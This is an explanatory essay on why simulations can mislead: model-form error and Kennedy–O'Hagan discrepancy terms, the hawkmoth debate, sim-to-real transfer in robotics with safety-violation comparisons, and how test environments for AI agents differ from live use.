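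NASA had better evidence for its parachute model. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had paid particular attention to how Curiosity's capsule would rock beneath the parachute. NASA could also check its model against wind-tunnel tests at similar speeds and measurements from earlier Mars landings.

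A safe landing is weak evidence that a simulation was accurate, because the design's safety margins may have absorbed the simulation's errors. The Schiaparelli inquiry offers a more direct comparison. In many runs of NASA's own model of the parachute opening, the capsule rotated too fast for its sensor. NASA's engineers knew about the crash when they ran the model, but the inquiry concluded from earlier wind-tunnel and flight data that such violent motion was to be expected. Those data covered only the parachute, and NASA had no earlier landing to compare with the simulation of the hovering stage and its cables.

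## Why can more simulation runs fail to reveal a missing variable?

Every simulated descent of the Schiaparelli lander used the same parachute model, so no number of runs could have shown the swinging caused by canopy changes that the model left out. Repeated runs are good at finding dangerous combinations of the variables in a simulator, but they cannot add a variable that its developers omitted.

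### Numerical error, uncertain values and wrong equations

Numerical error occurs when a computer solves the right equations inaccurately, as it did for the Sleipner platform. Verification can find this error without data from the real system.

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values for quantities in a model, such as how much one unit of steam heats a tank. Engineers can measure these values more carefully, or run the simulator with many plausible values and see how much the results vary.

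Model-form uncertainty is doubt about the equations themselves, including whether they contain every variable that matters. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) distinguish it sharply from parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values used in the equations. If the structure of a model is wrong, no choice of values will make the model right. Running it with smaller time steps or random values won't expose the error, so someone has to validate the model against the real system.

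### What a million runs can establish

Suppose a preview runs a plan $N$ times with randomly drawn values, and no run ends in harm. By a standard rule of thumb, we can then be 95% confident that the simulator's own rate of harm is below $3/N$. For 10,000 runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, and for a million it is 3 in a million. The risk in the real world also depends on whether the simulator is missing something:

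$$P(\text{harm}) = q\,h + (1-q)\,p$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the simulator lacks some important mechanism, $h$ is the probability of harm if it does, and $p$ is the probability of harm if it doesn't. The runs estimate $p$. Suppose $q$ is 1% and the missing mechanism would certainly make the plan harmful. Going from 10,000 runs to a million then lowers the upper bound on the risk from 1.03% to 1.0003%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from $q$, which the runs give no information about.

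Atmospheric models of the early 1980s did not predict the ozone hole because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles. These reactions let chlorine from industrial gases destroy ozone quickly. A government could have run such a model thousands of times with different temperatures and winds to test a limit on those gases, and never seen a hole over Antarctica. Scientists found the hole by measuring the ozone there.

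### The discrepancy equation

Statisticians can give the missing part of a model its own term. The standard way to do so comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, published in 2001:

$$z_i = \eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

An observation $z_i$, made under conditions $x_i$, is the sum of the simulator's output $\eta$, which depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$, a discrepancy $\delta$, and random measurement noise $\varepsilon_i$. The noise varies between measurements and averages out, but the discrepancy stays the same when the measurement is repeated under the same conditions.

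Ordinary calibration leaves out $\delta$ and adjusts $\theta$ until the simulator fits the data as well as it can. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, show with a very simple machine why this can mislead. The machine turns effort $x$ into work. At low effort each unit yields 0.65 units of work, but friction takes a growing share as effort rises, so the true output is

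$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20}$$

The simulator has no friction and predicts $\theta x$. If we fit it by least squares to exact measurements at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, we get $\theta \approx 0.558$.

| Effort | True work | Predicted work | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | −10% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.12 | −6% |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.67 | −1% |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.23 | +3% |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.58 | +29% |
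| 20 | 6.50 | 11.16 | +72% |

The fit is good enough for many purposes up to an effort of 4, but the prediction at 20 is badly wrong. Collecting more data in the original range can make the estimate of $\theta$ more misleading, because the uncertainty shrinks faster than the error. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) fitted the machine model to noisy measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements, the estimate was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, about three standard deviations below the true value of 0.65. With 91 measurements, the estimate was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, more than six standard deviations below the true value.

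Suppose a mine needs this machine to do at least 8 units of pumping work at an effort of 20. A preview that draws values of $\theta$ from the second estimate predicts about 11.4 units, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The requirement is 14 standard deviations below that prediction, so a million runs would almost certainly all pass. The real machine would do only 6.5 units, so the mine would flood.

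### Why data alone cannot separate the parameter from the discrepancy

Adding $\delta$ to the equation makes the model's error explicit, but for any value of $\theta$, some discrepancy curve makes the total match reality exactly. At an effort of 4, the true output of 2.17 could be 2.60 plus a discrepancy of −0.43 (if $\theta$ is 0.65) or 2.24 plus a discrepancy of −0.07 (if $\theta$ is 0.56). Unlimited measurements up to an effort of 4 would determine the total precisely, but not how much of it is the model's output and how much is discrepancy. At an effort of 20, the discrepancy would have to be −6.5 for the first value of $\theta$ and −4.7 for the second, and neither number can be worked out from those measurements.

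Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan represented the discrepancy $\delta$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical description of an unknown smooth curve. Its predictions were correct within the range of the data. Beyond that range, no data constrain the estimate of $\delta$, so it drifts back to zero and the forecast returns to that of the uncorrected simulator. O'Hagan's forecast was acceptable at an effort of 6, but it gets worse further out.

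Knowledge from outside the data can decide between explanations that fit equally well. O'Hagan specified that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort, because no effort produces no work. He also specified that it starts out flat, so that $\theta$ represents the machine's efficiency before friction matters, and then slopes downwards as losses grow. With realistic assumptions of this kind, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter, but they had written the true equation themselves and so knew what to assume. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), which reworks the same example, notes that such strong conditions on the discrepancy's slope are not easy to obtain.

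### The range in which someone has checked the model

A model's validation domain is the set of conditions under which someone has compared its output with reality. The model of the simple machine has been checked only for efforts up to 4, so a plan to run the machine at 20 falls outside its domain. Columbia's foam block was likewise outside the tested range of the Crater formula. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* suggests judging a model by its estimated discrepancy across the whole range of intended uses instead of by how well it fits the data. This gives a better idea of how far to trust the model, but it requires many measurements.

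New plans tend to fall outside the domain, partly because they are often meant to do something nobody has done before. Cost can also lead planners to choose options outside it. Suppose a planner needs about 11 units of work and can run either five machines at an effort of 4 or one machine at 20. The fitted model predicts the same output for both, so the planner picks the single machine and saves the price of four. The five machines would have delivered 10.8 units, but the single machine delivers 6.5. The planner wasn't trying to exploit the model's error, but chose the untested option because the error made it look like better value.

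A simulator can also err in either direction, depending on which data it was fitted to. O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium, then cools as the medium does. Its true peak temperature is 12.17 on an arbitrary scale. A simulator fitted only to readings from before the peak predicted a peak of about 19.4. When fitted to readings from both before and after the peak, the same simulator predicted 11.85, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the safety limit were 15, the first fit would raise a false alarm. If the limit were 12, the second fit would lead to a missed harm, even though its data covered the peak.

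Staying inside the domain is therefore no guarantee. People also describe the domain using the variables they know about. An engineer who has tested the machine at every effort from 0 to 20, but always with fresh oil, may record the domain as "0 to 20" without mentioning oil. A plan to run the machine at 10 for a year would then appear to fall within the domain, even though the machine was never tested with old oil.

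### Can a tiny error in the equations ruin a forecast?

The simple machine fails because someone uses it far from its data. Frigg and colleagues argue that some models can fail at home, through an error almost too small to see. Their example is a pond whose fish population changes from week to week. Let $r_t$ be the number of fish in week $t$ as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The model is

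$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

and the true rule mixes in a little of another curve:

$$r_{t+1} = 0.9\times 4r_t(1-r_t) + 0.1\times\tfrac{16}{5}\,r_t\left(1-2r_t^2+r_t^3\right)$$

Given the same population this week, the two rules' predictions for next week never differ by more than 0.005. To represent imperfect measurement, Frigg and colleagues started with 1,024 possible populations and ran them all forward under each rule. After two and four weeks, the two sets of results overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped at all, so the model gave high probability to populations that would not occur and almost none to those that would.

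The failure is fast because the model roughly doubles small differences each week, on average. An error of 0.005 in the first week can grow to about 0.04 by the fourth and 0.64 by the eighth, which is most of the range from an empty pond to a full one. Measuring the fish perfectly wouldn't help, because the error comes from the rule. *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, makes the same point about forecasting methods that vary only the starting conditions.

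Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,048 randomly chosen starting clouds and found that the eight-week forecasts agreed with the truth in only about a quarter of cases. They also simulated 2,048 casinos, each with a million pounds, that used the model to set odds on the population four weeks ahead, a range at which the forecasts look good. Most of the casinos were bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last one closed after 40, although the gamblers knew nothing that the casinos did not.

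The casino is a harsh test because it pays a thousand to one on any event the model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance, and it keeps no margin for itself. A small error in the probability of a rare event then costs it a fortune. Safety checks often depend on the probability of a rare and damaging outcome, so they have the same weakness, but a sensible operator would leave a margin.

Frigg and colleagues extend the argument beyond fish using the idea of structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a slight change to its equations leaves its behaviour essentially the same. Mathematicians have proved that some systems with more than two dimensions are not close to any stable one. Frigg and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a nonlinear model should have to show that it is stable. They call the danger from small errors in a model's equations the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy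 with the butterfly effect, which comes from small errors in starting conditions. They acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof that such errors in the equations generally make forecasts drift apart.

Critics have disputed that step. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), by the philosopher Eric Winsberg and two co-authors, grants that small changes in a model's structure seem to ruin forecasts in some cases, but questions how common this is. They argue that a lack of structural stability shows only that a small error can become large, not that it will, and they want each model judged separately. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) objects that the case against climate models rests on an analogy that may not carry over to many predictive models. In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer think the pond argument underrates the statistical tools for handling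 model error, though they concede serious limits for climate models. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith reply that the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors fail.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that the two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Both accept that structural error can be a real worry, and they differ mainly over how widely it applies. The theorem about unstable systems cannot settle that disagreement, because it is compatible with whole classes of climate models being stable.

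*Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (Dethier, 2021) offers a useful test for anyone who has to approve a plan, which is whether a particular conclusion would survive small, plausible changes in the assumptions. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow substantially, so astronomers can still predict the planets' positions next century very well. Even Newton's theory, which has the wrong structure, misplaces Mercury by only about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width per century.

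Dethier's example of a conclusion that would not hold up comes from the history of astronomy. A planet's acceleration falls with the square of its distance from the Sun if the Sun is at one focus of its elliptical orbit, but rises in proportion to that distance if the Sun is at the centre. For a nearly circular orbit, seventeenth-century astronomers could hardly distinguish the two cases with their instruments. Data that fit both models equally well would have supported opposite forecasts of the acceleration of a planet twice as far from the Sun.

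The result of Dethier's test on a preview depends on the plan and the time horizon. A two-week forecast for the pond may be good enough to set next week's fishing quota, but an eight-week forecast should not justify any decision. Requiring evidence of stability seems reasonable when an action is irreversible and similar forecasts have no track record. When there is a track record, as there is for forecasts of tomorrow's weather, it is better evidence than a theorem.

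### What helps

Physical bounds can replace a confident but wrong prediction with a range that reflects what is unknown. In the mine example, suppose we have exact measurements of the machine up to an effort of 4. If friction never makes the machine more efficient as effort rises, its output at an effort of 20 is at most 10.8 units. If extra effort never reduces output, it is at least 2.2 units. The true output lies within this range, whereas the million simulation runs clustered around 11.4. Because the range extends both above and below 8 units, nobody yet knows whether the machine can reach that output.

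One extra, well-chosen test can then show whether the plan will work. At an effort of 10, the machine does 4.33 units. If each extra unit of effort yields no more than the one before, the output at 20 cannot exceed 7.9 units, so the plan fails. This conclusion depends on the measurements being accurate and the assumption about diminishing returns being correct.

Precise data can also show that the equations are wrong without anyone guessing what is missing. *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, from an online textbook, describes history matching as a popular alternative to Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach. The method discards every parameter value whose predictions are too far from the observations. If measurements of the simple machine are accurate to within 0.03 units, the reading at an effort of 1 requires $\theta$ to be at least 0.589, while the reading at 4 requires it to be at most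 0.549. No value fits both, so the fault must lie in the form of the model or in the measurements. With errors of up to 0.3 units, values from about 0.47 to 0.62 fit all the readings from 1 to 4, so the method does not detect the missing friction.

Digital twins can check for such signs continuously because they keep receiving measurements. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration form a smooth or correlated pattern. The simple machine's errors form such a pattern, since the prediction is too low at efforts of 1 to 3 and too high at 4. The article also describes a repeated procedure that updates the parameters and the model's error together. This improves the correction wherever measurements arrive, but conditions that nobody has measured still require prior knowledge.

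If a digital twin has no discrepancy term, the model's errors may distort its estimates of parameters and sensor noise. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) tested this with simulated blood pressure. The data came from a three-component model of the arteries, but the fitted model had only two components. The error in the estimated arterial resistance grew with the effect of the missing component. The fitted model also overestimated the noise in the pressure readings because it had no separate term for its own error. An operator who sees the estimated sensor noise rise should therefore suspect the model as well as the sensor.

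Digital twins of similar systems can share information. In *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022), doing this for simulated individuals cut the uncertainty about two properties of their arteries by a third to a half. It worked because every individual's model lacked the same component, and the omission had very similar effects in each case. For a patient whose arteries differed from the model in some other way, the narrower estimate could understate the uncertainty.

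Monitoring has to test the kind of forecast a plan relies on, so a plan based on an eight-week forecast needs evidence of how earlier eight-week forecasts turned out. Someone who checked the pond model every week would see errors of at most 0.005 and might reasonably call it excellent, even though its eight-week forecasts were useless. Monitoring also detects a departure only after it appears in the real system, which is too late for an action like the one that spoils a batch of chemicals.

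A preview also needs a third result besides pass and fail, for plans outside the conditions in which anyone has checked the model. Nuclear training simulators already have to warn the instructor when a scenario goes beyond their limits. A strict version of this rule would block almost every new plan, since each is new in some respect. The result is more useful if it states which variable is out of range and by how much, for example "effort 20, tested only to 4", because the approver can then ask for a test at 10 instead of another million runs.

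## What has robotics learned about moving from simulation to reality?

The pump's approver had to ask for one extra real-world test. Roboticists can usually run such a test dozens of times, so they have both simulated and real results for the same controllers, which blackout and spaceflight inquiries rarely have. Most of these controllers are policies that act on data from the robot's cameras and joint sensors.

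### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to a robot's dynamics, perception, actuation and system design.

Dynamics covers how the robot and the objects around it move. A real fingertip flattens against a cup and may stick or slip, but many simulators treat the contact as a single point with a simplified friction rule, so a grip that holds in simulation can fail in reality. Friction also varies with speed, so an arm that relies on one fixed value may push a box too far. A motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops when the robot accelerates hard and as the battery ages. Simulators rarely include the battery, so a legged robot may fall short on a jump that it always completes in simulation.

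Perception errors come from the sensors. A real depth camera leaves holes in its image at the edges of objects, and its noise depends on the surface in view. Many simulators add the same random noise everywhere.

Actuation is the step from command to movement. A simulated motor often delivers the requested torque at once, but a real one lags, and the manufacturer's hidden filters may alter the command. System design includes everything that engineers build differently in simulation and in reality. For example, a laboratory may give its real robot arm a "virtual wall", a software limit that stops the arm from hitting people. If the simulator leaves out this limit, the policy first encounters it on the real robot.

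### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification means choosing a simulator's values so that its movements match recordings of the real robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, used it to build SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes for two common robot arms. They replayed the commands from real recordings in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded path:

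$$L(p,d) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t - x'_t(p,d)\rVert + \text{rotation error}$$

Here $x_t$ is the gripper's recorded position, $x'_t$ is its simulated position, and $p$ and $d$ are the stiffness and damping of the joints. A search program looked for the values of $p$ and $d$ that gave the smallest error, then repeated the search twice in a narrower range. Before the fitting, the simulated gripper missed a drinks can when it replayed a successful grasp, but afterwards it picked the can up.

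Recordings do not always determine physical values such as mass and friction. A block that is hard to push may be heavy, rough or both, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that many combinations of values can produce the same movement. The difference matters if a policy later has to lift the block.

When no values fit, engineers can train a neural network to predict the simulator's error and add its output at every step:

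$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t) + g(s_t,a_t)$$

The term $g$ is a learned residual model. It shares a weakness with Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term: no data constrain it outside the recorded conditions. A related method replaces one badly modelled part of the simulator. In 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations in a simulator of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with a neural network trained on data from the real motors. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the real robot without further training and could get it up after a fall.

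Engineers can also train the policy on a mix of simulated data, for variety, and real data, to correct errors from the simulation. One version of this method gives less weight to simulated experience that conflicts with what the real robot did.

### Training the policy to tolerate the gap

Domain randomization leaves the simulator's errors in place and trains the policy on many different simulators. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain property, such as mass, friction, lighting or delay. At the start of each practice run, the program draws a new set of values, $\xi$, from those ranges. The policy acts in that simulator, the training program adjusts it to earn more reward, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The quantity to maximize is the expected return over all the sampled simulators:

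$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\xi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

The inner average is over the possible runs, $\tau$, of the policy $\pi$ in one simulator, where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The outer average is over the simulators, in the hope that their range includes reality.

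Because $J$ is an average, a policy can score well while failing badly in a few of the simulators. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a variant, EPOpt, that instead trains on the simulators where the policy scores worst. It suits tasks where failure has serious consequences, but makes the policy needlessly cautious in others.

Engineers can also use real data to set the ranges. In SimOpt, a 2019 method, they train a policy, run it on the real robot, shift the ranges until simulated runs resemble the real ones, and train again.

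*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared measurement with randomization on a motor-controlled pendulum. The "real" pendulum was a second simulator whose mass and length the training program had no access to. The initial guess was 1.0 for both, but the true mass was 2.0 and the true length was 1.5. Scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

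| Measurement runs | How the policy trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | Across the whole plausible range | −749 |
| 5 | At the fitted values | about −420 |
| 10 | At the fitted values | −344 |
| 50 | At the fitted values | −337 |

Ten measurement runs produced almost all of the possible improvement. Randomizing across the whole range produced almost no improvement, even though the range included the true pendulum, because a policy trained for every plausible pendulum was mediocre on each. The policy may also have needed longer training. Once there were any measurements, randomizing around the fitted values lowered the score. The fitted values were still well off after 50 runs, with their distance from the true values falling only from 1.12 to 0.64, so a better score on this task did not require an accurate model.

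Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that the experiment's setup favours measurement, because both pendulums followed the same equations and only two numbers were unknown. The result supports measuring whatever can be measured before randomizing the rest. It cannot show how to prepare for friction or delay that the simulator leaves out, which is the harder problem for a preview.

### What has crossed the gap

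In an early demonstration of visual domain randomization in 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. A year later, Tan and colleagues found that randomizing the physics was not enough on its own for a four-legged robot, and that they also had to improve the model of its motors.

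In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube, varying the simulator's settings over ranges that widened automatically as the policy improved. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing drone in simulation, using residual models fitted to real flights to correct for differences between the simulator and reality, and the drone beat human world champions.

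More recent work has extended the method to new robots and to policies that use ordinary colour cameras. In 2025 Ai and colleagues trained walking policies on about a thousand simulated bodies, and the policies worked on two real robots that were not among them. SplatSim, published the same year, builds its simulated images from scans of real scenes. Its policies succeeded in 86.25% of real trials, against 97.5% for policies trained on real data. That is a good result for a method that needs no real demonstrations, but its policies failed more than five times as often. Soft materials remain difficult. In a 2018 test that He and Xu cite, a policy trained in simulation succeeded about 90% of the time at the easiest cloth task but only about 40% of the time at folding cloth diagonally.

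He and Xu also graded the evidence for 43 claims about moving from simulation to reality. Of these, 34 came with a comparison that isolated the method's effect, but only three of those 34 also reported how much results varied between repeated trials. He and Xu found no comparison that an independent group had repeated. The robots did work, but the exact percentages reported are less trustworthy.

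### Does a simulated score predict the real score?

A policy can work well on a real robot even if its simulated score was wrong. An approver needs the score itself to be informative, and since 2024 many groups have tested this directly by running the same policies in both settings. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If policy $i$ succeeds at a rate $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then

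$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is near 0 when the simulated scores give no guidance. Li and colleagues added a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|y_i-y_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big]$$

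For each policy, the metric looks at every other policy that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real-world performance, so swapping two nearly equal policies is penalized only slightly.

Neither measure says whether the success rates are right. Suppose three policies score as follows:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real failures | Simulated failures |
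|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 97% | 30% | 3% |
| B | 80% | 98% | 20% | 2% |
| C | 90% | 99% | 10% | 1% |

The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0, both perfect scores, yet the simulator understates every failure rate tenfold. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on a simulator for surgical robots, adds a third measure that does detect the problem, the mean bias error. It is the average of $x_i - y_i$, which here is 18 percentage points.

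### Simulators that rank policies well

SIMPLER ranked six policies on three tasks, with an average correlation of 0.92 with real-world results and a rank violation of 0.056. The common shortcut of checking how closely a policy reproduces recorded human actions scored 0.31 and 0.375. SIMPLER also predicted an effect that nobody had looked for. The success rate of the policy Octo-Base changed from 0% to 29% with the colouring of the simulated arm, while RT-1-X was less sensitive. Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two when Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper.

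A simulator that predicted real-world results well for older policies may not do so for newer ones. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER's results correlate poorly with reality for recent general-purpose policies. SIMPLER also uses a fixed photograph as the background, which does not work for a camera that moves with the robot's wrist. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), SIMPLER's ranking of five policies had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.60 with their real-world ranking. If there were no ties, two of the ten pairs were in the wrong order, although the rank violation of 0.064 suggests that the misordered policies were close in ability.

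PolaRiS instead builds its scenes from a few minutes of video, and its average correlation with real results was 0.9. Briefly training the policy further on simulated images can raise the correlation, but the tested policy then differs slightly from the one that will run on the robot. Simulators that learn to generate video have also improved quickly. In 2025, Jain and colleagues found that the openly available ones handled physical contact poorly. In 2026, *RoboWorld* reported a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot tests, across eight policies, using about 100 hours on one graphics processor.

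Many of these studies compare only a handful of policies, and a random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of being correct. *H2RBench* (2026) pools its results across tasks because rankings of four methods are unstable.

### The same simulators can misstate how often policies fail

*DREAM* (2026) reports that simulation ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies averaged 50% and 55% success on the real robot but 41% and 43.5% in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a video simulator based on Google's Veo also underestimated real success.

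This bias is not inevitable. In *WorldComposer* (2026), the simulated and real rates are nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.91. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that careful work on a two-armed robot's simulator cut its average error from 17.5 points to 7.

A simulator that underestimates a robot's success rate is not necessarily a safe guide, because the failures it produces may not be the ones that happen in reality. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* and most similar work record only whether each run succeeded or failed, not how the robot reached that result. *X2Real* (2026) also compared the movements. On one task, a policy succeeded in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, "but in different ways". On another, a simulated robot that misplaced a pair of glasses could fold their legs, which left it in a situation that the policy could not handle.

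The most worrying results concern safety. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three policies in matched simulated and real scenes, and recorded separately whether the robot finished its task and whether it broke a safety rule on the way. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for finishing the task and 0.88 for finishing it safely, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations.

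In a tabletop scene with clutter, the two settings agreed well at first. None of 90 simulated runs was unsafe, and only 4 of 90 real ones were. Then the experimenters changed the target object's appearance or moved the objects:

| Policy (30 runs in each setting) | Finished, simulated | Finished, real | Unsafe, simulated | Unsafe, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 18 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| π0 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
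| GR00T N1.6 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

Simulation still showed no unsafe runs, but 53 of the 90 real runs broke a rule. More simulated runs would not have helped, since four fine-tuned policies completed 3,300 of them across the benchmark's whole family of clutter tasks without a violation. By the rule of thumb for runs without harm, that puts the violation rate in simulation below 0.1%, compared with 59% in the changed real scene. Task completion rates would not have revealed the problem either, because π0.5 completed tasks more often on the real robot than in simulation.

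Simulation predicted too many unsafe runs in some cases and too few in others, so an approver could not have corrected the forecasts by adding a constant margin. In a drawer-opening task, π0 was unsafe in nine simulated runs and four real ones. After a similar change to the scene, it was unsafe in six simulated runs and fourteen real ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from the experiment itself. The simulated and real scenes matched only approximately, each task had one physical setup, and a human operator judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as an initial study. Even so, the disagreement is a strong reason to validate a simulator on the harm in question rather than on overall success.

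### Correcting a simulated score with a few real trials

If some real trials are possible, they can correct a large simulated sample. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with prediction-powered inference. Testers run $n$ trials on the real robot and recreate each in simulation, then run $N$ more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate of real success is

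$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i)$$

where each $x$ is the outcome of a simulated run and each $y$ that of a real one. Suppose 10,000 simulated runs succeed 95% of the time. In 50 paired trials, the real robot succeeds 80% of the time and its simulated counterpart 94%. The correction is −14 points, so the estimate is 81%.

The extra simulated runs improve precision only if simulation tends to succeed and fail on the same trials as the real robot. If outcomes vary equally in both settings, this simple formula is more precise than the 50 real trials alone only when the trial-by-trial correlation is above 0.5. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still have a lower correlation than that, because rankings compare each policy's average result. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a case of low correlation in which the simulated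 runs added no precision.

### From robot policies to a single plan

Much of robotics' success comes from policies that adjust, for example by pushing harder when a box is heavier than expected. Domain randomization improves a policy during training, but it cannot give a fixed plan, such as a public announcement, the ability to adjust. A preview in simulation has to judge that plan as it stands.

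Roboticists can also repeat a test after a failure. Peng and colleagues made 360 runs on a real robot, many of them unsafe, and could set up the scene again each time. The standard procedure that Aljalbout and colleagues recommend includes testing on the real robot, then changing the simulator and training further. An irreversible plan cannot be repeated in this way, so testers have no set of paired simulated and real trials from which to calculate a correlation or a bias. Robot policies sometimes benefit from a simulator's errors, and a planner that searches for high scores may likewise favour plans that do so.

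A good ranking is still useful for choosing between plans. If a simulator with a strong record ranks one way of shutting down a plant above another, the operator has reason to prefer it. But the better plan may still be too dangerous to carry out, and approval depends on how likely the harm is. For actions that recur, such as routine switching on a power grid, operators can build the kind of record that roboticists have by recording each forecast of harm alongside the outcome, but no such record exists for a kind of plan that nobody has carried out before.

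## Does previewing its actions make an AI agent safer?

Developers can often preview a software agent's actions on the same programs it will use, whereas a physics simulator only approximates a robot's surroundings. Previewing has still had mixed results, because agents meet conditions in live use that their test environments lack, and a correct forecast doesn't help if the agent ignores it.

### How an agent's test environment differs from live use

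*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between tests and real use under four headings borrowed from robotics. Observation covers what the agent reads. Test requests tend to be in tidy English, while real users make typos and write in many languages. Action covers the tools the agent can use. Most tests offer a few distinct tools, but those in a real installation may overlap or even share a name. Transition covers what happens after the agent acts. Test tools usually answer at once, but real ones time out or return half a reply. Reward covers what counts as success. Most tests score only whether the agent got the right result, but its owner also cares how long the tools take and how much they cost.

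Testing an agent only in English can greatly underestimate its error rate in another language. An agent asked something in Chinese may pick the right tool but fill in a field in Chinese where the program accepts only English. In figures that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% for English requests to 28.5% for Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of all four differences on the same tasks. It ran 21 models on clean and altered versions of 199 tasks, each a single request. The tasks were altered in 22 ways, each modelled on a bug report or a published finding.

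| What changed | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Typos in the request | Under 5 points |
| Tools on offer | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Result of the first tool call | A time-out error | About 30 points |
| Advertised cost and speed of the tools | A costlier tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |

Zhou and colleagues examined cases where one small model failed to recover from an error. In roughly half of them it made a wrong call, and in the rest it made no second call. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 32-billion-parameter version of a model called LoopTool lost 51 points to misleading tool labels, compared with 43 for the 8-billion version. Domain randomization, a robotics method of training on many varied environments, helped a 3-billion-parameter model somewhat. It reduced the points lost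 to misleading labels from 45 to 33, and those lost to runtime errors from 32 to 23, even though the training included no runtime errors.

Twenty of the 21 models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was o4-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. Current leading models would probably do better. Every altered task also contained a fault, so the figures don't show how much accuracy an agent loses in ordinary use, where most tool calls succeed. The ranking matters more for previews, because agents coped worst with faulty replies and misleading labels, which a sandbox never produces if its stand-in tools all work correctly and are labelled accurately.

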